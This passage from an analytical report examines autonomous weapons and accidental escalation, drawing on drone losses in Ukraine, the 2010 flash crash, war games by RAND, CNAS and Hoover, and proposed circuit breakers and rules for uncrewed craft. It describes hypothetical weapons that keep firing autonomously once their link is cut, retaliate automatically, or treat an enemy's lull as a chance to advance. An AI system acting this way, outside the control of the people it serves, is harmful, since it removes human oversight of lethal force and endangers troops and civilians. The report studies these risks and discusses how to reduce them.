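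The closest recent figure is for drones shot down by their own side. In June 2026 a Ukrainian military spokesman said that Russian troops shot down one in six of their own drones, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. He said nearly one in four were lost to technical faults and one in five to broken fibres or flat batteries. The figures came from intercepted Russian messages, and a Ukrainian spokesman has an interest in making Russian troops look incompetent. It is also unclear whether they are shares of all drones or only of those lost. Shares of losses are more plausible, because otherwise around 60% of all drones would fail without Ukraine doing anything.

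Ukrainian units have the same problem. In a Business Insider report relayed by UNIAN, a manager at the drone maker Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and jamming one of the main causes of equipment loss at the front. The total lost this way is unknown. Soldiers sometimes panic and jam everything, and some carry scissors to cut any optical fibre they find, without knowing whose drone it controls. Risking a friendly drone can be reasonable when a soldier's life is in danger.

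To prevent such losses, pilots message neighbouring units before a flight, and the army's Delta software has a layer for tracking friendly drones. Ground robots seem to suffer less from friendly fire. DevDroid, which makes them, described the cases it knew of as minor accidents. That makes sense, because a slow ground vehicle gives soldiers more time to work out whose it is. A friendly jammer can still cut its link.

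### From a broken link to autonomy

Software that needs no link is one way to address these problems. Bidochko says developers are working on features including navigation without satellites, recognition of hazards, and the ability to carry on or turn back when communication fails. Some aerial drones can already do part of this. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one that navigates by camera and can either return home or fly on through the jamming.

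None of these functions requires a machine to choose a target. A robot could drive itself home and still need a person for every shot. But if jamming can stop a robot's gun from firing, its owners have a strong reason to let the gun work without a link, and a stronger one as jamming becomes more successful. The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link to jam.

A robot programmed to keep fighting by itself when it loses contact with its operator poses a particular danger of friendly fire. Its own side's jammer could cut the link and trigger the switch to autonomous fighting, probably close to its own troops. The Swedish demonstration of January 2026 covered, among other things, what a weapon should do when its link fails.

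Armies can respond to jamming without making their drones autonomous. The National Guard switched to fibre, which kept pilots in control. Ukrainian radio links have also held up well against Russian jamming, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. The pressure towards autonomy is therefore probably strongest where fibre is impractical and radio is unreliable, as radio often is for ground robots in a town.

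Those robots are also among the hardest to automate. RAND's commentary compares the task with driving a robotaxi, which is difficult even with road markings and traffic laws. Putting the necessary computers on board makes a robot more expensive, while putting them elsewhere means it needs a communications link again. Tollast expects Ukraine to solve the problem eventually. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian ground-robot unit, doubts that fully autonomous weapons belong on the battlefield at all. In Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko's *'Robots don't bleed'*, he asks how anyone could be sure that such a machine would tell friend from foe.

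### Can robots hold ground?

Tollast told the same reporters that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. Tanks can drive soldiers off a position, but it takes infantry to stop them from coming back through the cellars. The Lowy Institute writes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to hold ground and clear urban buildings. It cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

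The best counterexample is a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025. Zinkevych said no soldiers were there with it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. But it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times, and its commanders are the only source for the claim.

In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position by themselves and that its defenders had surrendered. Experts quoted in *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (The Moscow Times, 2026) said the announcement was mainly a PR move. Even if it was accurate, taking a position whose defenders surrender is much easier than holding an apartment block, where someone has to search the rooms and anyone hiding there may be a resident.

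## The stock market crash of May 2010 as a model for escalation between machines

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within 36 minutes, an event known as the flash crash. Nobody intended the crash, which happened because trading programs belonging to different firms reacted to one another. Several writers have since argued that opposing weapons could interact in the same way. The reported robot assault near Lyman cannot be used to test that idea, because people controlled most of the machines, so the argument still relies heavily on this one event in finance.

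### Thirteen minutes down, twenty-three minutes up

The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published their findings that September. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on the day of the crash. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

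The company left the selling to a program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the minute before, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this rule from the official report.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms avoid holding much for long, so their programs soon resold the contracts, often to each other. In the 14 seconds before trading stopped, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200.

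All this trading raised the market's volume, and the selling program was set to sell more when volume rose. If the fast programs passed 10,000 contracts among themselves in one minute, the selling program would add 900 contracts to its sales in the next minute, even though no new buyer had appeared.

By 2.45 p.m. the E-Mini had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, traders used the pause to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-Mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

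The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. More than 20,000 securities trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When a price was about to fall, their programs took the last available contracts at the old price before slower traders could. In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Deception is far more common in war than on a stock exchange, so his case is arguably the part of the crash most relevant to combat between machines.

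The fall took 13 minutes, which is slower than many retellings suggest and long enough for a person to notice and act, even though a single trade took milliseconds. Many people did act, by selling or by withdrawing from the market, and this deepened the fall. So the crash shows that people in the middle of such a chain may not understand what is happening and may do the wrong thing in the time they have, but it doesn't really show that machines outran human reactions.

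### From trading programs to weapons

The term "flash war" was in use by April 2015, when Defense One published a warning that many autonomous systems malfunctioning together could escalate a crisis, much as trading programs had in 2010. The argument's best-known advocate is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. His *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) points out that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that automatically halt market trading when a price moves too fast.

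Scharre set out the reasoning more fully in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. A force that reacts faster has an advantage, so each side feels pressure to take people out of the decision, even if it distrusts its own machines. Neither side can test its software against the enemy's, so nobody knows how the two will interact. If they begin to trigger responses from each other, the fighting may escalate before anyone can step in.

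Scharre adds that soldiers can follow an order such as "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war" by thinking about what their superior wants. He is not sure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

Later writers mostly repeat the comparison. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an error that sets off a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks between automated defences, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical flash crash with missiles instead of stocks. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an article with an invented history in which a flash war between the United States and China leads to a limited nuclear exchange on 17 May 2024. Neither side in their story had deployed fully autonomous weapons, which matters because a chain of hasty human approvals could produce much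 the same result.

### A model of shots and replies

A small model shows what the argument depends on. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Two forces, A and B, face each other. A's weapons answer each of B's shots with *a* shots on average, and B's weapons answer each of A's with *b*. If A fires once, B fires *b* shots back and A then fires *ab*, which completes one cycle. After *n* cycles, A's fire has changed by a factor of:

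(*ab*)^*n*

The exchange grows if *ab* is more than 1 and dies out if it is less. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 1.2, so that each side answers five shots with six. Neither side would look reckless, but *ab* is 1.44, and after ten cycles the fire has grown about 38-fold. If a cycle lasts five seconds, that takes 50 seconds, and a commander who needs two minutes to understand the situation and intervene would be too late to prevent it.

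The next table gives A's rate of fire, starting from one shot per cycle, at the moment this commander finally steps in.

| Replies per shot (A, B) | Length of a cycle | *ab* | A's shots per cycle after two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 5 seconds | 1.44 | about 6,300 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 60 seconds | 1.44 | about 2 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 5 seconds | 0.96 | about 0.4 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 5 seconds | 0.64 | almost none |

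Making each cycle last a minute helps only if someone is watching and uses the time to intervene. The fire still grows by a factor of 1.44 per cycle, so without intervention it would grow 38-fold in ten minutes instead of 50 seconds. But the commander now steps in after two cycles, when the fire has only doubled.

A cap on replies changes how fast the exchange grows, and it works even if nobody is watching. B can also impose one without A's agreement. In the third row, A's weapons are as aggressive as before, but the exchange dies out because B answers every five shots with four. But B then takes more fire than it returns, which few commanders would accept for long.

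An exchange of fire that dies out can still do harm. If each side answers every shot with 0.9 shots on average, a single mistaken shot leads to about ten shots in total, and in a city each of them can hit a flat.

### One false alarm in a divided city

In a hypothetical case, sides A and B are separated by a ceasefire line that follows a river through a city. Each side has patrol drones, gun turrets and counter-drone systems. A's counter-drone system mistakes a gull for an attack drone and fires. The rounds miss the gull and land among B's positions on the far bank. One of B's turrets automatically fires back at the gun. This step is plausible, since Altmann and Sauer (2017) mention in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that some advanced automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire. A's patrol drones then detect the turret and attack it.

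A third force makes this much more dangerous. Suppose each force answers every shot from any other force with an average of 0.6 shots. With two forces, each shot leads to 0.6 replies and the exchange soon ends. With three, two forces answer each shot, so it leads to 1.2 replies and the fire grows as quickly as in the first example, even though no force has become more aggressive. This assumes that every force sees every shot and treats it as hostile, which would rarely be entirely true, but when small drones lack IFF, a third force has little way to tell which shots concern it.

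People could have broken this chain in several places. A second sensor might have rejected the gull. A geofence could have kept A's gun from firing towards the far bank. B could have set its turret to wait for an operator, or at least for a second burst. After that, a local commander could have telephoned the other side to explain. The Forge's essay suggests extending crisis hotlines from political leaders to the operational level of armed forces for such cases. A call takes minutes, though, so it would have helped only if something else had already slowed the exchange.

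Buildings make the outcome harder to predict. They hide many weapons from one another, which reduces return fire. They also reflect sound, so a turret that locates gunfire by its noise may fire at the wrong building and draw in people who had no part in the exchange.

### Flight times and magazines

Unlike a trade, which takes effect almost at once, a weapon has to reach its target. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cross 500 metres. If both sides reply with drones, a cycle lasts at least 36 seconds, and the fire only triples before the commander steps in. A bullet covers the same distance in about a second, and a laser beam arrives immediately. Five-second cycles are therefore plausible for guns, lasers and jammers at short range, and opposing forces in a city are likely to be that close. Between distant missile bases, the flight time alone would give people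 several minutes to intervene.

Ammunition also runs out. In the model's first 50 seconds, the two sides fire a total of about 225 shots, which a few machine guns could manage. By two minutes the total is nearly 38,000, and most turrets would be empty long before that. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that a single faulty weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

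Running out of ammunition would thus probably end the automatic exchange, but not the crisis. By then soldiers might be dead on both banks of the river, and commanders who still had ammunition elsewhere would have to decide how to respond. A flash war may be more dangerous as the start of an ordinary war than as a fight between machines alone.

### Can armies refuse automatic retaliation?

Most automated defences shoot at an incoming missile or drone, not at whoever launched it. Destroying a missile kills nobody on the other side, so it gives them little new to respond to, and *b* is close to zero. Two cities could have fully automatic defences of this kind without any risk of a spiral between them. The danger comes from weapons that automatically return fire, or from treating the loss of a drone as an attack. War games by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg offer some reassurance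 on the second point. The Forge's essay notes that players in them retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft.

Sceptics doubt that armies would ever give machines enough freedom for a flash war. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore the larger military process around them, and rates the real risk from them as low. On nuclear weapons, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that armed forces want systems that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so neither has much reason to automate the decision to retaliate. These are good reasons to doubt that a government would automate a major counter-attack, but they are less convincing for a cheap weapon in the hands of a small unit. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, a drone was apparently sent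 to a petrol station with nobody watching, despite the larger military process around it.

Altmann and Sauer report the argument that a robot could wait longer than a soldier before returning fire, because it has no instinct for self-preservation. If it is cheap, its owners can let the enemy destroy it while they find out what happened. Altmann and Sauer nonetheless expect competition to favour speed. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that America would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than human reactions, but conceded that a less scrupulous rival might force it to reconsider.

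The strength of this pressure depends on the target. An army loses almost nothing by waiting ten minutes before it strikes a depot, but a gun that has just fired may move within a minute, so waiting for approval often means missing it. Armies therefore have most reason to want automatic return fire, which is also the form of retaliation that produces short cycles.

### Why markets recover

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the market soon recovered from the crash, whereas the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic. When a sound company's shares fall to a fraction of their value, investors expect to profit by buying them, and their buying pushes the price back up. Nobody earns a comparable reward for calming a firefight. The exchanges could also cancel the most absurd trades afterwards, but deaths in combat are irreversible.

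However, stopping does more good in war than in a market. Switching everything off was part of the problem in 2010, because each trader who stopped trading left one fewer buyer and the price fell further. If two forces exchanged fire across a river by accident, a side that stopped firing would remove the enemy's reason to fire back, so switching everything off would be a fairly good response as long as the other side was not using the accident to attack.

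### Circuit breakers without an exchange

After 2010, American regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose something similar for the battlefield. Their "escalation metric" would combine measurements such as the number of combatants, the spread of the front and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too fast, software required by treaty would pause or reduce offensive operations by all AI systems on both sides. Reconnaissance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

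The proposal acknowledges its central weakness. An exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through its computers, but no institution has similar control over two armies. The proposal also acknowledges that a pause could favour an aggressor who reaches the main objectives without triggering it, and would accept some tactical defeats for the defender to avoid a larger war. It is hard to imagine a government agreeing to this while enemy drones are over its capital, or trusting that the enemy had really installed the software.

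Even under a single authority, circuit breakers need a lot of adjustment. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short next time. On 24 August 2015, with the new breakers in place, 19% of exchange-traded funds fell by 20% or more, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). The breakers also halted trading for bad reasons, because they compared each price with a reference price that, according to an SEC document, was often skewed if a share had not traded in the opening auction. Most halts involved such shares, and the exchanges changed the rule in July 2016. An escalation metric would need a reference level too, and nobody knows how much shooting is normal in a besieged city.

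A limit on one's own weapons avoids many of these difficulties. A force could let each turret return fire, say, three times before it needs a person's approval to continue. This requires no treaty, referee or radio link, whereas a remote "kill switch", as Defense One pointed out, works only while communications do. The enemy could use decoys to exhaust the limit, so it should apply only to return fire and not to shooting down incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could be fatal.

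Agreements between opponents could still help after shots have been fired. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that automation could make an accident escalate into a larger conflict more quickly, but says it might instead give leaders more time. For example, if a commander has two minutes to decide, a computer that identifies a false alarm in two seconds leaves most of that time.

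### Has there been a flash war?

There is no documented flash war, and Scharre describes it as a future danger. He told 80,000 Hours that forces have rarely used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat. He expects fighting at machine speed along a whole front to be several decades away. It may come sooner, given how quickly autonomous drones have spread in 2026, but the drones known to choose their own targets have attacked places and vehicles, and no enemy machine is known to have responded to them automatically.

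The closest real escalation that began with a drone was driven by human decisions. On 10 February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The fighting stopped after Russia intervened, according to The Forge. Somebody chose to go further at each step, so slow human decisions don't guarantee that a conflict won't escalate. Russia's role was roughly that of the Chicago exchange in 2010, and two forces fighting over a city can't count on an outside power to step in.

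*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns of a slower route to escalation. Just as cheap robots make it easier for a commander to order another assault, autonomous weapons could make it politically easier for a government to start small conflicts that may grow. Better software would not fix this, because the effect gets stronger as the weapons improve. The 2018 exchange fits this concern better than the flash crash model, because Iran would probably not have risked a crewed aircraft on that flight.

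The lack of a documented flash war is only weak evidence that one can't happen, because opposing forces have seldom allowed their machines to respond to each other. Similarly, a market with only one trading program could not have had a flash crash. The SEC (2020) found that automated trading generally improves markets in normal conditions, while some types may worsen periods of stress. Years of uneventful service by automated turrets would likewise be little help in predicting what happens when two sides' turrets first fire at each other. Researchers have therefore turned to war games, where people can test such exchanges without casualties.

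## The RAND war game of 2020 and later experiments on escalation

In a war game, people play the leaders or commanders of opposing sides, and organisers tell them the results of their decisions. Armed forces use such games to explore wars that have not happened. The autonomous weapons in these games exist only on paper, so people have to decide how they behave.

The best-known example appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues wrote for RAND. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely consequences too severe. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong describes the question behind the game as whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

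### A future war around Japan

In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. Fukuda recounted the moves in December 2020, writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", a central AI system that supported Chinese decisions. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China watched the exercise but did not respond.

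China's AI next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of the allies' autonomous aircraft. Nobody had died yet, but the allies decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus, damaging them and causing casualties. The allies withdrew beyond missile range and China declared victory. The game stopped there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

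Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong recalls that it was "a different game" after the first human deaths.

### How much did speed matter?

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

The moves Fukuda describes are better evidence of misunderstanding than of excessive speed. The Americans could not work out the purpose of the blockade of a single port, and a slower blockade would have confused them just as much. Fukuda suggests that the Chinese side may have considered the submarine campaign low-risk because its targets had no crews, but Japan and the United States evidently disagreed. The first deaths came when human players lost patience and decided to sink the submarine. None of the turning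 points seems to have depended on a person having too little time, except possibly the shooting down of the submarine-hunting aircraft.

So the game supports the worry that opponents may misread what a machine is doing even when they have plenty of time to think, which is somewhat different from the worry in the flash-war argument.

RAND also compared how the two sides divided decisions and danger between people and machines. On the allied side, people made most of the decisions and machines faced most of the danger. China entrusted many decisions to AI, while its forces still included crewed ships and submarines. RAND considers the allied arrangement less likely to escalate, since people can intervene and losing a machine matters less than losing a crew. But it also left the allies reacting to China, which largely chose when to escalate, so a military planner could conclude from the game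 that the more dangerous arrangement is also the more effective one.

Wong's memory of the first deaths fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a drone provokes less retaliation. But that doesn't make drones safer overall, because each side may attack them more readily. As an invented example, suppose two attacks a year on crewed aircraft each have a 30% chance of starting a wider fight. The chance of at least one such fight in a year is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If drones replace the aircraft, the chance per attack might fall to 5% while the number of attacks rises to 20, which makes the yearly chance 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Something similar happened in the game, where attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

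### What one game can show

A game can show that a path to war is possible, in the sense that people who know the subject may choose each step along it. This is useful because, as the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out, nobody can list the things that have not occurred to them. An analyst listing ways for China to escalate, for example, would probably have left out the one-port blockade.

One game provides very little evidence of how likely the path is. Even if only 5% of such games ended in escalation, RAND could have played one of those, and its report would have read much the same as if the figure were 95%. Repeating the game reduces the uncertainty slowly. If seven games out of ten escalated, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from about 35% to 93%.

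Even a precise rate of escalation would apply to the game and not to a real crisis. Players know that nobody will die. Organisers also have good reason to choose a tense scenario, because a game in which both sides withdraw on the first day would teach them little about escalation.

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, much of a game's value lies in how and why players reach their decisions, especially if they play only once or twice, so the discussion afterwards is essential. By that standard, the most useful result of RAND's game is that the Americans could not understand the blockade, and the missile attack at the end matters less.

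Public games also leave out information that could change the result. The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), a briefing for players, forbids any discussion of real-world plans or classified material. That is sensible for a game whose results will be public, but it means players can't use the real instructions for when a ship's crew may switch its defences to automatic. Those instructions could greatly affect the result.

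Organisers of war games sometimes decide in advance that a machine will fail. Keating (2026), *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes in Vox a Hoover Institution game that the journalist Joshua Keating took part in in autumn 2025. The players act as China's military leadership and cautiously keep a ship-defence AI under human approval. The system still malfunctions, fires on an American vessel and kills some of the people aboard. American politicians demand retaliation, and US ships begin joint patrols with Taiwan's navy.

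This is accidental escalation, but the malfunction was scripted, so the game is not evidence that such a system would fail or that a human in the loop would fail to stop it. The game does let researchers study how people respond to such an accident. That may be the more useful question for them, because engineers can measure a failure rate by testing the weapon but can't use those tests to find out whether a president would believe an apology.

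### Autonomy settings as a signal

Players in RAND's game used different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment, as the allies did with their missile defences near the Senkakus. A threat to fight is more believable if the side making it can't easily back down. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) gives the example of the American brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961. The brigade served as a tripwire, because a Soviet attack on it would almost certainly have brought the United States into a war.

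A weapon in automatic mode could be a tripwire without soldiers. If the enemy crosses a line, it fires, even if its owner's leaders have lost their nerve. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of autonomous craft that attack any foreign vessel coming within a set distance. What happens depends on whether the craft work predictably and whether the approaching force understands what they will do:

| Do the weapons work predictably? | Does the enemy understand the threat? | Sacks's name for it | Result |
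|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tripwire deterrence | Both sides know what crossing the line will do |
| No | Yes | Tripwire bluff | The enemy believes in a line that may not hold |
| Yes | No | Single-side uncertainty | The enemy has to guess whether the line is real |
| No | No | Brinkmanship deterrence | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks seems right to consider the first situation the most stable, but it may be very hard to achieve. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the choice between remote control and autonomy among the things a rival cannot readily verify. The difference is mostly in the software, so an autonomous craft can look exactly like a remotely operated one.

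If a rival can't check whether a government's weapons are in automatic mode, the government can easily bluff. Suppose, for illustration, that an opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is determined to fight. A determined government would announce automatic mode 90% of the time, and a bluffing one 80% of the time. The announcement should therefore raise the opponent's estimate only to 53%. If the government instead sends a brigade, which a determined government would do 90% of the time and a bluffing one only 20% of the time, the estimate should rise to 82%. RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones makes sense for the same reason. Putting soldiers in danger is a serious sacrifice, and rivals can see that the soldiers are there.

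It is hard to tell whether the signal worked in RAND's game. China did not attack the exercise, but it may never have intended to. It then put pressure on Japan elsewhere, which a tripwire around a few warships could not prevent.

Switching a defence system to automatic also makes accidents more likely. An operator checking each alarm might dismiss many false ones, but if a commander switches the system to automatic to look determined, it fires at all of them. Over a city, a rescue helicopter could trigger such a false alarm.

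The most important signal in a crisis may be that a side wants to stop. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the report, writes in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that if one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to advance. They might also misclassify a show of resolve as preparation to attack.

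Ceasing fire is therefore a less reliable way to stop an accidental exchange of fire across a river. It works against turrets that only shoot back, but could fail badly against drones that search for undefended targets.

Sacks writes that recent war games have "demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well than people do, but a tabletop game cannot demonstrate anything about software that isn't in it. The claim is still plausible, because a weapon can recognise a signal of restraint only if its developers have given it some way to do so, and few people would think to do that for a gun turret.

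### Remotely operated vehicles as bait

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes two much smaller games that RAND also held, about ground combat. The researchers changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop war game to include robotic vehicles. Some were remotely operated and others fully autonomous, and some vehicles had AI that helped their users understand what was happening around them. An American force fought a Russian one, each about the size of a company (usually one or two hundred soldiers). The participants played one game as a baseline and one with the AI.

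The remotely operated vehicles did poorly, with disadvantages that the enemy could exploit more easily than those of autonomous or crewed vehicles. This result partly reflects the designers' assumptions, since the rules made systems vulnerable to countermeasures such as jamming. That vulnerability was still a good guess, as Ukraine's ground robots have since had serious trouble staying connected to their operators.

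Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. This is sensible in a war that has already started, since an enemy who shoots at the robot gives away a position and kills nobody. It would be much riskier along a tense ceasefire line, where a commander who sends a robot forward to see who shoots is trying to provoke the first shot. A neighbouring unit may not know that the robot was meant to be lost, and an automatic turret may not be set to allow for that.

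The Russian side could stay where it was because the Americans had fairly little surveillance and artillery or other indirect fire. That part of the game is now out of date because cheap drones provide both. Near Lyman, they reportedly found and destroyed the attacking robots. Tarraf and colleagues present their work mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to agree on what such vehicles should be able to do. Two games are enough for that, but far too few to measure how much better an autonomous vehicle would fight.

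### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran another game to test whether agreed rules could keep drones and robotic ships from starting a crisis. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reported on it in March 2024. In a South China Sea crisis set six years ahead, the United States sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against China. Both powers had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines.

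Tom Shugart, a former submarine commander who works at CNAS, had drafted several possible sets of rules. Some existing rules, such as the duty to keep a lookout at all times, make little sense for a vessel without a crew. Other agreements don't cover uncrewed ships. Shugart favours building on existing rules, including the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies have agreed to.

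CNAS proposes three stages. First, the United States and its allies would announce rules for their own uncrewed craft, keeping the right to suspend them at any time. Next, Washington and Beijing would make small changes to their existing agreements on safety at sea and in the air. The last stage would be a fuller agreement, in which both sides would:

- provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with uncrewed ones
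- avoid blinding an uncrewed craft's navigation and collision sensors or its control links
- fly uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimise danger to others
- keep nuclear weapons off all uncrewed craft.

Either side could exempt its craft from every rule except the nuclear one for as long as it wanted. The report also recommends defining zones that armed uncrewed craft would stay out of, and creating a way to show that an operator has lost control of a craft.

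These rules mostly concern things that the other side can check. A ship's crew can see where a drone is, how fast it is moving and what lights it carries, and can compare its broadcast position with the radar. They can't see whether it has instructions to shoot back if attacked. CNAS lists such instructions as hard to verify, along with how a government will react to losing a drone. In the feedback model, these two things determine whether an exchange of fire grows or dies out.

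The experts in the game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to do so or broke a promise to. Rules adopted by only one side could still reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that an encounter becomes dangerous if either craft does something unexpected, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If one side's rules cut its own chance to 2%, the risk falls to about 12%. If both sides adopt them, it falls to 4%. In this example, one side acting alone gets nearly half the benefit. Shugart told Breaking Defense that America would be giving up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway.

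The calculation assumes that China's behaviour stays the same. That behaviour might get worse, because a captain who knows that American drones always turn away at a certain distance could force them out of an area. CNAS mentions that a rival may provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. But even if nobody published the drones' rules, a rival could learn them by watching for a few weeks.

Past agreements have had limited success. A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies reduced the number and severity of collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. Agreements restricting Chinese and Indian forces along their border did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, though they may have kept the death toll down, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. An agreement might not have stopped the Russian aircraft that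 harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and collided with it.

CNAS accepts that both sides might drop the rules in a full-blown crisis, because each might want to use drones as a limited step between doing nothing and risking people's lives. Breaking a rule could also worsen the crisis if the other side treated it as a reason to retaliate. The rules are meant to keep an incident on an ordinary day from becoming a crisis, which is a more modest aim than stopping a war.

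The report covers only the sea and the air, where craft have room to avoid each other, but some of its ideas might still work in a divided city. Both sides could keep armed robots out of a strip along the ceasefire line, and each could see whether the other complied. A loss-of-control signal could also help during a ceasefire, because soldiers could destroy a runaway robot without treating its arrival as an attack. An enemy could fake the signal, but would gain little if the other side's rule was to shoot the robot and not retaliate against its owners. The signal would be pointless in the middle of a war, when nobody would expect Russian soldiers to spare a Ukrainian robot that drove towards their lines with its link broken.

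### A sceptical experiment

Some researchers think these dangers are exaggerated. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of "a great deal of hype" about what military AI will do to deterrence. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that nobody has properly tested the claims about AI and escalation, which rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games designed to illustrate a problem. RAND's game was of this last kind.

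CSIS tried to do better with a randomised experiment in early 2023. Its 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. All represented Green State, which had promised to defend its small ally, Orange State, against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that they told only one group how much AI Purple had in its military and government.

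The game had three rounds. In the first, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, each with an intensity from 1 to 6. In the second, Purple fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked much more widely and hit Green's early-warning radars and airfields.

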